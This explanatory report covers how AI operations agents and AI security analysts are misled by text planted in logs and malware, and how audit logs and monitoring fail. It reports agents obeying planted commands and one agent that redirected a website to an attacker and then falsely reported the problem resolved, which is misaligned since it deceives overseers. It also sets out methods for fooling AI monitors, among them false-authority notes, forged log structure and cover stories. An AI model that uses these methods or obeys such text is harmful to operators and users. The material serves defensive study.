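The assumption is weakest for the traces of other AI agents. In the refund agent's traces, for example, the customer's and the courier's words may be what an investigator needs. Pasquini and colleagues recognise that many language model applications would lose their usefulness without untrusted text. AIOpsShield is therefore better suited to agents that repair ordinary servers than to agents that diagnose other agents.

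### LogJack and differences between models

AIOpsDoom's main tests covered only two models, both from OpenAI. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) compared eight models from seven developers in April 2026. Shah wrote 32 attack texts and 10 harmless controls, and placed them in realistic cloud records such as server logs, error reports and software build output. Each attack text contained an instruction to run a command, such as one that would give an account more permissions, copy data to an outsider or install malicious code.

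Each model worked as a debugging agent and saw each text five times, which gave 160 attack trials and 50 control trials per model. Shah repeated this under three sets of instructions. The first allowed the agent to investigate and fix problems, the second told it to report its findings without fixing anything, and the third told it to carry out fixes directly. The test software intercepted every command, so none ran.

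The table shows how often each model issued the planted command word for word and how often it issued any command that Shah's software classified as dangerous. All columns except "Planted command, report only" use the first set of instructions.

| Model | Planted command | Any dangerous command | Planted command, report only | Dangerous command on harmless controls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% | 44% |
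| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

The controls help separate the effect of an attack from a model's general tendency to run commands. Some controls described incidents that staff had already resolved and the steps they had taken, to test whether a model would repeat those steps. Llama issued dangerous commands in 44% of control trials, so it would be a risky operations agent even if nobody attacked it. Claude Opus 4.6 issued them slightly more often on the controls than on the attack texts, so its 15.6% rate under attack is poor evidence that the attacks influenced it.

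Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued a planted command, but it issued other dangerous commands in 19.4% of attack trials and in none of the control trials. The planted text apparently changed the model's behaviour without fully controlling it. These figures are less certain than the word-for-word rates, because Shah identified dangerous commands with simple text patterns and had not validated them.

Recognising an attack did not always stop a model from acting on it. Sonnet flagged the planted text in 72% of attack trials, more often than any other model except Opus. Gemini once removed a suspicious web address from a planted command, then issued the rest of the command, which would have changed a setting on a live system.

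The wording of the attack also mattered. In all five trials of each, GPT-4o resisted an obvious attack labelled "SYSTEM OVERRIDE" and obeyed one that cited an invented company procedure. When a model responds so consistently to the same text, five trials provide little more information than one. Shah gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 2.3% for Sonnet, but the calculation treats all 160 trials as independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

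Telling the agent only to report was an easy and effective precaution for most models. It cut Llama's rate from 86.2% to 30% and left every other model's at 2% or lower. It also eliminated dangerous commands on the controls. But the instruction did not remove the agent's tools, so Llama could still disobey it and often did.

Input filters were much less useful. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield and an open-source filter from ProtectAI each caught one of the 32 attack texts, and Google's Model Armor caught none. Amazon's Bedrock filter does not inspect what an agent's tools return, so it never checked the logs. The filters could detect the same attacks when Shah removed the surrounding log format. Timestamps and error codes seem to have made the attacks look like routine records.

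LogJack has several limits. One person wrote all the texts and judged how well each was disguised. The agents could issue any command, which many companies would not allow, and none of them was a production system. Developers have also replaced several of the models. Newer models aren't necessarily safer. The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked Into Running It* (2026) reports that the AI Now Institute found that planted text written for Sonnet 4.6 also worked on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, although that text was in a project file instead of a log.

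### Demonstrations on commercial monitoring services

Sonnet 4.6's score of 0% on LogJack didn't carry over to a different test. In August 2026, Tenet, a start-up that sells security for AI agents, demonstrated an attack called GhostJacking on agents connected to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that it succeeded 90% of the time against Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6. The two rates don't contradict each other, because the tests used different attack texts, agent software and measures of success. A model's score in one test may not apply to an operator's own system.

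The 90% figure comes from the Cloudflare attack. Cloudflare's firewall blocked a malicious request and recorded part of it word for word in its log. An analyst then asked an agent to review the blocked requests. The agent mistook the planted text for a security finding and changed the records that direct visitors to the company's website, so that visitors went to the attacker instead. It then reported the problem as resolved, as Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) describes.

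Sentry, which tracks software errors, gives websites a public key for submitting error reports, so outsiders can submit false reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* covers an earlier version of this attack, for which Tenet claimed an 85% success rate. Agents ran the attacker's code even when instructed to ignore untrusted data.

In the August version, Sentry's own AI agent, Seer, read the false report and presented the attacker's fix as its own conclusion. A coding agent trusted Seer and ran the code. To stop this, an operator would have to remove the planted text before Seer read it, because afterwards the advice appears to come from a trusted source.

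These were researchers' demonstrations, and Tenet has a commercial interest in the threat, so independent tests would be stronger evidence. Tenet says the monitoring services acknowledge that they cannot fix the weakness themselves. If so, operators have to limit what their agents can do with the logs they read.

### Limiting tools and requiring approval

An operator can prevent much of the harm without recognising the planted text. Shah recommends three measures:

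- **Fewer tools.** An agent that can only read logs cannot install software or change permissions, whatever the logs tell it to do.
- **Human approval.** The agent can propose a change, but a person must confirm it before it happens.
- **Checks on commands.** Fixed rules let the agent read data freely, hold changes for approval, and block the most dangerous commands.

Command checks partly worked in LogJack because dangerous commands often have recognisable forms. They would be less reliable against AIOpsDoom's downgrade, which can look like routine maintenance. To block the downgrade, the shop would need a list of approved software versions and package sources, and a rule that rejects everything else.

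Tenet also recommends blocking an agent's outbound network access by default, which would stop it from downloading an attacker's code or sending data to the attacker. That wouldn't necessarily prevent the Cloudflare attack, because the agent changed the website's records through a connection that the operator had authorised. The operator would need to withdraw the agent's permission to make such changes, or require approval for each one.

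Requiring approval slows repairs, which is a drawback if the shop bought the agent to handle faults at night. The shop could let the agent restart a service on its own, since a mistaken restart usually does limited damage, but have it wake an engineer for approval before it installs software or changes a security setting.

The engineer also needs to see the log entry behind the agent's conclusion, because AIOpsDoom's repairs resemble common ones and the agent may support them with true details such as the server's version. If the approval request shows the entry and marks the parts that outsiders can write, the engineer can see that the advice to upgrade the server came from a username. AIOpsShield's templates already identify those fields, so an operator could use them to mark the text for people as well as to hide it from the agent.

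## Planted log text that hides an attack from an AI analyst

An agent that can only read logs and report on them can still mislead the people who rely on it. Some security teams use an AI analyst, a language model that labels suspicious events, summarises them or advises how to respond. An attacker can try to make the analyst dismiss his attack. Suppose he tries to break into a shop's customer database, and the analyst reports the attempt as routine traffic. The log still records the attack accurately, but no alert goes out and nobody opens the log.

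### The Watchtower experiment

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) measured how often planted log text hides an attack from an AI analyst. As in AIOpsDoom, the attacker is an outsider who can write to the logs only through public services. A single request can contain both the break-in attempt and the text meant to hide it.

For each test, they generated 200 artificial log entries. In 120 of these, the entry recorded an attack, such as trying stolen passwords or slipping commands into a database, and contained planted text in a field that outsiders can write. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then labelled the entries, summarised them or recommended a response. Pandey and Bhujang tried four kinds of planted text:

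- **Plain override.** The text tells the model to ignore its instructions and call the entry benign.
- **False authority.** A note claims to come from a security administrator who has already approved the entry.
- **Imitated structure.** The text copies the marks that close a log entry and adds a forged verdict, as if the analysis were finished.
- **Fake encoding.** The text is an ordinary command that looks like encoded data.

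The researchers ran every combination with no defence and with each of three defences. For "labelled fields", they put each field in tags and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The other two built on labelled fields. A keyword filter replaced suspicious phrases before the model read them, and constrained output limited the answer to a few fixed options.

The table shows how often the planted text succeeded on malicious entries. It succeeded if the AI analyst labeled the entry "benign", wrote a summary that hid the attack or accepted the planted verdict, or advised doing nothing. Fake encoding never worked, so the table omits it.

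| Task | Planted text | No defence | Labelled fields | Keyword filter | Constrained output |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Label | Plain override | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Label | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label | Imitated structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary | Plain override | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Summary | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary | Imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
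| Advice | Plain override | 9% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| Advice | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Advice | Imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

The margin of error for the main figures is about 7 to 9 points either way, so small differences between defences may be chance.

Plain overrides such as "ignore previous instructions" never changed a label, even when the model had no defence. A simple simulator that Pandey and Bhujang built from older research results had predicted that these overrides would hide 92% of attacks from an undefended model. A team that tests its AI analyst only with plain overrides could therefore find no problem and still be vulnerable to the other methods.

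Across all tasks and all four kinds of text, the average attack success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with constrained output, the strongest defence. Two of the four kinds rarely or never worked, which lowered both averages. An attacker who used only the other two, false authority and imitated structure, would have succeeded about half the time with no defence and just under a quarter of the time with constrained output.

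### Why summaries fail most

Labelling an entry takes one decision, but summarising it requires the model to decide which details matter, what to leave out and how to express doubt. Planted text can affect each of those decisions. If the text contains a forged ending followed by a verdict, the model may also treat the verdict as a conclusion to repeat in the summary.

Planted text with imitated structure spoiled 96% of undefended summaries, but Pandey and Bhujang counted none that explicitly labelled the attack benign. Instead, the model omitted the attack, described it mildly or concluded that nobody needed to act. The count of zero may be too low, because the one spoiled summary they quote does call the entry benign. Even so, a monitor that searched the summaries for a "benign" label would have missed nearly all of these failures, including those where the summary left the attack out.

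Instead, the shop could compare each summary with the alerts from its ordinary detection rules. If a rule detects a database attack that the summary doesn't mention, software can send the original entry to a person. This would work only for attacks that the rules detect.

The amount of surrounding log text can matter too. *The blind sentinel*, from the Emerging Evaluations Project, describes tests of a log summariser on five small open models. The planted text was meant to make the summary direct staff to the attacker's email address. It succeeded in 16.1% of 2,250 runs overall, but in 60.4% when the summariser had only ten log entries, one of them planted. With 50 entries and one planted, the model read the planted entry every time and never obeyed it. With 100, the search step never selected the planted entry, so the 0% success rate there does not measure the model's resistance.

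A large log is still a weak defence, because analysts often narrow a search to a few suspicious entries before they ask for a summary, and the attacker's entry is likely to be among them.

### Constrained output and false authority

Constrained output, which combines labelled fields with restricted answers, was the best defence on average. In the labelling task, however, adding the restriction to labelled fields raised the share of attacks hidden by false authority from 15% to 33%.

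Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the restriction comes too late because the model has already read the supposed administrator's note. They think the model's deference to the note makes it choose "benign" more often when it has only a few options. They did not test this explanation, which refers to a choice between two answers even though their description of the method includes a third, "suspicious". The cause therefore remains uncertain.

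Although a fixed format keeps the attacker's words out of the answer, they still affect which answer the model picks. In summaries, however, the same restriction cut the success rate of attacks that claimed false authority from 44% to 24%. An operator therefore has to test a defence on each task the analyst performs.

### Tests on models from 2026

GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, the logs were artificial, and the attacker could not change the planted text after a failed attempt. Newer tests address some of these limits, but their results differ widely.

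In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested three production models with 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them hostile. The planted text was meant to hide an attack, raise false alarms, extract information or take over the model's output. Without defences, it succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. Splitting the text across several entries, to get past filters that check one entry at a time, succeeded 76.4% of the time. With input filters, stricter instructions and output checks combined, 8.4% of attempts still succeeded.

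Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, found almost no effect from fixed planted commands. He tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 4 in a simulated company, modelled on public descriptions of Google's systems. The models read alerts with up to 25 of the events behind them and decided whether a person needed to see each alert. Canale ran the same cases with and without the commands, which made Flash-Lite dismiss one additional attack and Gemini 4 none.

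The comparison matters because both models dismissed many attacks without any planted text. In one two-day simulation, earlier detection software had raised alerts for 39 attacks. Flash-Lite dismissed every alert for 17 of them, and Gemini 4 did so for 12. A test without a clean comparison could count such mistakes as successful injections. Pandey and Bhujang ran no clean comparison, but their fake encoding never worked, so GPT-4o-mini was probably not overlooking those attacks by itself.

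Canale then tested an adaptive attacker, in which another language model wrote text for the fields the attacker controlled, received the analyst's verdict and tried again. Without planted text, Flash-Lite had already dismissed 19 of 46 attacks. The attacker hid 22% of the other 27 on the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Gemini 4 had dismissed four of 28 attacks without planted text. The attacker hid 17% of the other 24 on the first attempt, and three more attempts did not raise that share.

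The successful texts were cover stories. One presented an intruder's program as a debugging tool that engineers had approved for an urgent repair. Others described a routine health check or cited a maintenance ticket. Canale had told the models to treat every field as untrusted data, but a cover story contains false evidence about whether an attack is happening, not a command that the models could refuse. The false diagnoses that misled operations agents worked in a similar way.

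This attacker saw each verdict, which a real outsider usually could not do. The models judged the case malicious in more than 80% of his attempts, so repeated attempts might expose him. The results come from one researcher's simulation, with few attacks against Gemini 4.

Real logging systems may also shorten or alter planted text before a model reads it. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster for the DEF CON 34 security conference, describes tests of which fields survive in a real company's log store and influence the agents that read it. The abstract gives no success rates.

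### Gaslight and malware aimed at AI analysts

Attackers have begun to put text aimed at AI analysts into real malware. *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (June 2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, described macOS malware that causes AI tools to misinterpret or abandon their analysis, "enabling data theft and system compromise". An AI system wrote this summary, which claims more than the original research found.

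*macOS.Gaslight* (2026), by SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, describes malware that gives an intruder remote control of a Mac and can steal browser data, command histories and the file that stores passwords. SentinelLABS linked it with high confidence to a cluster of North Korea-aligned activity. Someone had uploaded the sample to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, on 22 May.

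The researchers found 38 fake system messages inside the program. Some claim that the computer has run out of memory or disk space, or that the session has expired. Others warn of injection attacks. Markers around the messages imitate the layout an AI analysis tool might use for its own prompts. SentinelLABS concluded that the messages were meant to make the tool stop, cut short or refuse its analysis.

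The researchers reached this conclusion by examining the file without running it. They don't report testing the messages on an AI tool, or any case in which the messages deceived one. The malware uses separate code to steal data, so the theft doesn't depend on the messages. VirusTotal's static scanners had not flagged the sample by 23 June, but this is not evidence that the fake messages work, because those scanners look for features of known malware.

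SentinelLABS also lists earlier attempts. In 2025, the security company Check Point described a Windows proof of concept that used a single instruction to evade AI detection. The leaked code of the Shai-Hulud malware contained a string meant to stop Anthropic's Claude Code from analysing it. These cases and Gaslight show that people are writing text to thwart AI analysts, but they don't show how often it works.

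Gaslight's text is in a program file, while the Watchtower text was in logs. Gaslight's text also seems designed to prevent a verdict rather than produce a false one. As a simple precaution, the operator can send a file to a person whenever the AI analyst crashes, refuses or stops early. The attack could still succeed if the software treats a missing verdict as a clean result.

### Showing which log fields support a verdict

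A cover story is easier to catch if the AI analyst has to show where it got its evidence. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that the model cite the specific fields behind any "benign" judgment, and that the display show where each field came from. They also advise against letting the model recommend inaction unless software can check the evidence.

The shop's AI analyst might dismiss 500 failed logins as an approved security test. The shop should reject that explanation if the analyst cites the browser name, which visitors supply. If the analyst cites a test booking in the shop's own calendar, software can check that the booking exists and covers the right time and systems. AIOpsShield would hide the browser name, but an investigator may need it to recognise the attacker's tools.

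*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) presents a design that applies part of this idea. A language model plans the investigation, while a separate program with no language model searches the logs and records the results. The verdict must cite entries in that record. An empty search result counts as an unresolved gap unless it establishes a harmless explanation. If an attacker invented a ticket number, the search for that ticket would find nothing and the question would stay open.

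A model can cite real evidence and still reach the wrong verdict. In Canale's tests, both Gemini models cited only events that were in the evidence, yet both dismissed real attacks. Canale also trained a small model on labelled alerts, and two versions of it dismissed 16% and 27% of attack alerts even though 99% of their citations were to the attack's own events. Citations are still useful because a person or a fixed rule can check them.

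Canale's more effective protection limited which alerts the model could dismiss. Fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts straight to people, and the model could close the others only if it stated at least 90% confidence. Over three simulated two-day periods, the detection software found 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 would have reached people whatever the model decided. Gemini 4 hid none of the other 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. But in three new simulations, it hid four attacks.

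The adaptive attacker failed to hide any of the seven attacks he targeted in this system. Gemini 4 dismissed the alert he was trying to suppress in two of them, but each attack had also raised another alert that his text couldn't reach. The confidence requirement was less dependable. It never stopped Canale's small trained models from dismissing an alert, because they stated 90% confidence in every answer.

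## Missing entries in Microsoft Copilot's audit logs

When an AI analyst misreads a log, a person can still check the original entries, but only if the software recorded them. Two Microsoft products have omitted entries or parts of entries. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's files and email, sometimes read a file without recording which one. Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents, failed to record changes to those agents' security settings.

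The software never wrote the missing entries, so nobody had to delete or alter anything to cause these gaps. A hash chain would not have exposed them, because it reveals only changes to entries that were written.

### What Copilot's audit log should contain

Suppose an employee asks Copilot to summarise a salary review. Copilot finds the file among those she has permission to open, passes its text to a language model, and returns a summary with a link. The company's audit log should then record the exchange. According to Microsoft, this record shows who used Copilot, when and in which application. Its AccessedResources field lists all the files, emails and other items that Copilot accessed to answer her. The record identifies the messages but does not include their text.

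When Copilot reads a file for a user, the audit log contains only the Copilot record, without the ordinary file-access event that would appear if the user had opened the file directly. If the Copilot record leaves out the file, the log does not show that the file was read.

According to *Office 365 for IT Pros* (2024), a guide for administrators, each audit event has two parts. The first has the same layout across all Microsoft 365 products and includes the user and the time. The developers of each product control the second, which is where Copilot's list of files belongs. This list had been incomplete before. Microsoft's *AccessedResources field populated in Purview for Meeting Copilot Interactions* told customers that, until an update in March 2024, the list was empty when people asked Copilot about a meeting, even though Copilot had used the meeting's transcript to answer.

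### Reports in 2024 and 2025

Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the AI security company Zenity, raised the problem at the Black Hat conference in August 2024. In the abstract for Zenity's talk *Living off Microsoft Copilot*, his team promised to show how an attacker could take data out "without generating logs". Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* lists a demonstration of reaching sensitive content "without leaving a trace". *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers* (Schwartz, 2024) reported Bargury's claim and his statement that Microsoft's red team, which tests the company's products by attacking them, knew about his presentations.

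These sources do not explain how the method worked, and Zenity Labs' *A Summary of Zenity Research Published at BlackHat 2024* (2024) does not mention the audit log. The link between the method and the flaw Microsoft fixed in 2025 comes mainly from Zack Korman, who found the flaw independently and later credited Bargury with disclosing it a year earlier.

Korman is the chief technology officer of Pistachio, a company that sells security training. On 4 July 2025, while trying to produce audit entries to test a new product, he noticed that some were missing. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that he then found he could cause the omission by asking Copilot not to link to the file it summarised. He says this worked on any file, including files that Copilot had not previously opened for him.

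The flaw hid what employees did with files they could already open. It did not give them access to other files, because Copilot is limited to the signed-in employee's permissions. Someone about to join a competitor could have gone through client files without leaving the evidence that the employer would later look for. Entries could also go missing by accident, so a gap in the log would not show that an employee had done anything wrong.

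The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, found no description of specific harm. This is only weakly reassuring, because the missing log entries might have revealed such harm.

Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft immediately. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft's status page said it was still reproducing the problem. On 2 August Microsoft told him that the full fix would follow on 17 August and that he could publish from 18 August. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* describes a single test after the fix. The writer asked Copilot for a summary with no link or reference to the file, the kind of request that had previously triggered the flaw, and the audit record listed the files Copilot had read.

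### The apparent cause

Korman showed that Copilot's audit log could omit a file when the user asked for no link to it, but he did not explain why, and neither did Microsoft in the replies he published. In a Hacker News discussion copied on the website frontpage, one commenter guessed that the software recorded a file when it displayed the link, not when it gave the file's text to the model.

That explanation would fit what Korman saw. As long as every answer linked to its sources, the links would match the files the model had read. When a user asked for no link, nothing would trigger the record, even though the model had already read the file. The accidental gaps would also make sense if Copilot sometimes left out a link without being asked. This is an inference from outside, and only Microsoft could confirm it.

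Other commenters suggested that Copilot had read a copy of the text stored in a search index without opening the file. That might explain why no ordinary file-access event appeared, but not why asking Copilot to leave out the link made a difference.

Operators can avoid this design in their own agents. In the refund example, the code that calls the payment tool should write the audit entry when it sends the money. If the shop instead built its entries from the agent's replies, a customer might keep a refund out of the log by asking the agent not to mention it.

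### An empty log or a missing file name

Korman writes that the audit log "is empty" when the user asks Copilot not to include a link. Office 365 for IT Pros says that the event was logged, but without the file's name. The German technology site heise, in *AI assistant*, describes an "empty log entry", which is closer to the second account. All three may be describing the same thing if Korman meant only that the log showed no file access. The difference determines how much evidence an investigator would have.

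Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* includes a sample record with an empty list of files. The record still shows the user, time, application, network address, and identifiers for the conversation and its messages. It also shows which document the user had open in Word, but a user in the general chat window may have no document open.

| Investigator's question | If no event existed | If only the file name was missing |
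|---|---|---|
| Did this employee use Copilot that day? | The audit log cannot show it | Yes, with the time and application |
| Which file did Copilot read for her? | Only records outside the audit log could help | The conversation identifier may lead to the text, if the company kept it |
| Who has read the salary review? | A search by file misses her | A search by file misses her |

An investigator who already suspected the employee would therefore be much better off if the second account is correct, but one who started from a leaked file would miss her in either case. Microsoft tells investigators who want to filter by AccessedResources to export the records and filter them separately, but that would return only the records in which the file is listed.

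An investigator could not identify the incomplete records just by searching for empty lists, because a question that requires no file can also produce an empty list. The investigator would need to look at the conversations to tell which records were incomplete.

Those conversations may survive elsewhere. Office 365 for IT Pros points to compliance records in employees' mailboxes and to an API that retrieves their Copilot history. After the fix, the mailbox records contained the full reply in encoded form and a list of the files Copilot had consulted. The writer thought Microsoft had recently changed what these records stored, so older ones may lack the list. An investigator might still recognise the salary review from the summary's text, but would have to read many conversations to find it.

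Combining records of Copilot activity from different sources is still difficult. According to Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a consultancy, Microsoft published a playbook in June 2026 to help investigators reconstruct this activity from three of its security products, none of which shows a whole AI session on its own. The playbook's searches can combine existing records, but they cannot recover a file name that Copilot never logged.

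### Microsoft's decision not to notify customers

Korman asked Microsoft when it would issue a CVE, a public identifier for a security flaw. Microsoft replied that it issues CVEs when customers need to take action to stay protected. Microsoft would apply the Copilot update, so customers had nothing to install.

Korman objected that this contradicted Microsoft's policy. As heise notes, Microsoft had promised in 2024 to issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers did not need to act. Microsoft then told him that it had rated this flaw "important", one level below "critical", so the promise did not apply. Korman accepts that this reason is consistent with the policy, but he thinks the policy is wrong. On 14 August, Microsoft told him in a call that it had no plans to disclose the flaw to customers either.

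He mainly argued that the fix could not restore entries missing from the old logs. Companies use these logs to investigate incidents, provide evidence in lawsuits, and meet legal duties such as those in HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Any company that had used Copilot before 18 August might be relying on an incomplete log without knowing it.

Microsoft's reasoning works for flaws whose risk ends when the company installs the update. In this case, though, customers could have checked whether an earlier investigation had relied on Copilot's records, and saved the mailbox records before their retention settings deleted them. An ordinary notice to administrators would have been enough to prompt this, so Korman's case for telling customers is stronger than his case for a CVE.

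Korman is less convincing on how many logs were affected. He says any organisation with Copilot licences probably has an incorrect log, but he gives no figure for how often the omission happened by accident. He could not provide a screenshot of an accidental case because Copilot had shortened his chat history. Microsoft may know the true rate, but Korman says the company gave him no reason to think he had misjudged the scope.

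### Unrecorded changes in Copilot Studio

On 29 August 2025, twelve days after the date set for Copilot's fix, researchers at the monitoring company Datadog found gaps in another Microsoft audit log. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that four types of administrative change to an agent left no entry, although Microsoft's documentation said they would.

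| Change | What an attacker could have done without an audit entry | After the October 2025 fix |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Let people use the agent without signing in | Unreliable again |
| Application Insights | Turn off this separate service's log of the agent's conversations | Unreliable again |
| Sharing | Give the agent to the wrong employees | No new fault reported |
| Publishing | Put an altered version of the agent into use | No new fault reported |

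The attacker would have needed permission to edit the agent, so they would have been an insider or someone with a stolen account. In the scenario Datadog describes, the attacker removes the sign-in requirement, turns off the conversation log and publishes the new version, then questions the agent from outside the company until it reveals its data. Because the conversation log is off and the audit log records only signed-in users' conversations, the company would have no record of what the agent revealed. It would also have no log entry for the changes to the agent.

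Datadog presents this as a possible attack and does not report that anyone carried it out. But operators had good reason to trust the log, because Microsoft says administrative logging is on by default and customers cannot turn it off.

The fault lasted from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025. It may have started earlier, since 29 August is when Datadog noticed it. Microsoft rated it "important" and fixed it by 5 October. Datadog's tests that month found all four events in the log, but on 13 November it reported that the authentication and Application Insights events were missing again. Microsoft planned another fix for mid-January 2026. After that, one of the events appeared some of the time. On 2 March, Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem.

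Datadog still considered both events unreliable when it published its account on 10 March. It has not added later test results to the post, and Microsoft's documentation still lists both events as logged. Operators therefore can't assume either that their own systems still have the fault or that it has been fixed.

The two unreliable events are also the most useful for catching the attack. Datadog's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Studio Application Insights logging modified* rule alerts on changes to the conversation log, because an attacker might turn the log off or redirect it to an account he controls. The rule searches for the audit event, so it doesn't fire if Copilot Studio never writes one.

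For the period before the fix, Datadog recommends checking sign-ins to Copilot Studio, log entries for created or deleted agents, and general calls to the service. These can show who was using Copilot Studio, but not which settings they changed. The operator can also inspect each agent's current settings. This would reveal an agent that is still open to anyone, but not one that an attacker had opened and later closed.

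### Testing a log with known actions

Datadog found the Copilot Studio gaps with a test that any operator can repeat:

1. **List the expected entries.** The vendor's documentation says which actions the log should record.
2. **Perform the actions.** Datadog created a new agent, changed its authentication and Application Insights settings, shared it and published it. A tester should note the time and account for each action.
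3. **Wait.** After 30 minutes, the log contained only two types of entry related to the test. Datadog waited 24 hours before concluding that the others were missing, because entries can arrive late.
4. **Look for each entry.** The tester compares what the log contains with what it should contain.

The last step has to check the contents of each entry. If Office 365 for IT Pros is right about Microsoft 365 Copilot, a test that checked only whether an event existed would have passed. A better test would use a file that contains an invented phrase. If the phrase appears in Copilot's answer, Copilot must have read the file, and the audit record should name that file. The tester can then repeat the request in different words, with and without a link.

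Searching by time and account is safer than searching by an event's exact name. Microsoft now lists the Application Insights event under a shorter name than the one in Datadog's report, so a search for the old name might miss an existing entry. A name change would not explain the missing authentication event, which has the same name in Microsoft's list and Datadog's report.

A single test can miss a fault that comes and goes. If the software drops one entry in five at random, one test has an 80% chance of finding nothing wrong, but ten tests have about an 11% chance (0.8^10). Repeating an identical request helps less if the fault depends on the request's wording, as Copilot's did. The operator also needs to run the tests regularly, because a cloud vendor can change its software at any time. An operator who had tested Copilot Studio in October 2025 and then stopped would have missed the failure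 in November.

The operator can test the alerts in the same way, by scheduling harmless changes to a test agent's logging and checking that each one triggers an alert. If an alert doesn't arrive, either the log entry is missing or something failed between the log and the person on duty.

Some entries are missing by design. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot Studio's logging excludes some channels people can use to reach an agent, and audit events contain identifiers and other details but not the conversation itself. An operator who needs those records has to collect them another way.

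A test covers only the actions someone thinks to try, and nothing in Microsoft's list of events would have suggested asking Copilot to leave out a link. Comparing the log with an independent record can find gaps that nobody predicted. The shop can match every refund in its payment provider's records to an entry in its own audit log, which checks real refunds as well as test ones. Copilot's customers had no such record of the files it read, because those reads did not produce ordinary file-access events.

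## Overloading the monitoring system

Software that records events correctly can still lose them when too many arrive at once. An attacker who can't edit a log may be able to flood the monitoring system with events, so that it crashes, discards data or raises more alerts than anyone can read.

### How varied requests could exhaust a server's memory

One way to cause a crash is to make every request slightly different. NVD's *CVE-2023-45142*, a US government record from October 2023, describes a flaw that allows this in an OpenTelemetry library for the Go programming language. The library counted the requests that reached a web application and labelled each count with the request's method (normally a standard word such as GET or POST) and the browser name sent with the request. The sender can set both to long random text.

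A metric with labels is a set of separate counters, called series, one for each combination of label values. If a shop counts requests by 5 methods, 10 response codes and 40 pages, it can have at most 5 × 10 × 40 = 2,000 series. Adding a label for 30 known browsers raises the maximum to 60,000. The software stores only the combinations that occur, so ordinary traffic would produce far fewer.

The number of series has no limit if senders can invent values. A million requests to the same page, each with a new browser name, create a million series. If each name is 1,000 characters long, the names alone take up about 1 GB. A program can write a log entry to disk and remove it from memory, but it has to keep the counter for each series in memory in case another request matches it.

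The library ran inside the application it measured and shared its memory, so an attack could have brought down the shop's website as well as its metrics. OSV's *GHSA-rcjv-mgp8-qvmr* (2023), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, lists as vulnerable only applications that collected metrics through this library and had no filter in front of them for unusual HTTP methods or browser names.

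Version 0.44.0 fixed the flaw by recording only well-known methods and removing the other labels that could take unlimited values. Operators who couldn't update could either exclude certain requests from the metrics, which took careful configuration, or turn these metrics off and lose part of their monitoring.

OSV also recommends grouping unfamiliar values under a single label, "unknown". A million requests with unfamiliar values would then add a million to one counter instead of creating a million counters, and a sudden jump in "unknown" would be easier to spot. The shop would lose the breakdown of unfamiliar browsers but could still find their names in its logs.

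Metrics for AI agents can have the same problem. If the shop labels its refund metrics with the conversation identifier, every conversation creates a new series, even without an attacker. The shop should record that identifier in the trace instead. Tool names can also create new series, even though the shop has only a few tools, because a model can try to call a tool that doesn't exist. The shop should check each name against its list of tools before using it as a label.

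### Similar flaws in 2025 and 2026

Several later flaws involve "baggage", a request header that programs use to pass context along with a trace. OSV's *GHSA-mh2q-q3fh-2475* (2026) reports that OpenTelemetry's Go library limited each baggage header to 8,192 bytes but did not limit their combined size. In a test, a request with 80 baggage headers made the server allocate about 10.3 MB of memory, 77 times as much as a request with one.

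Version 1.41.0 fixed that flaw but contained another. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-41178* (2026), versions 1.41.0 and 1.43.0 lacked an earlier check on the header's length, so the library processed oversized headers in full. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-41178* adds that the library logged the resulting errors by default, so an attacker could use the same request to take up processor time and fill the logs. Versions 1.42.0 and 1.44.0 have the fix.

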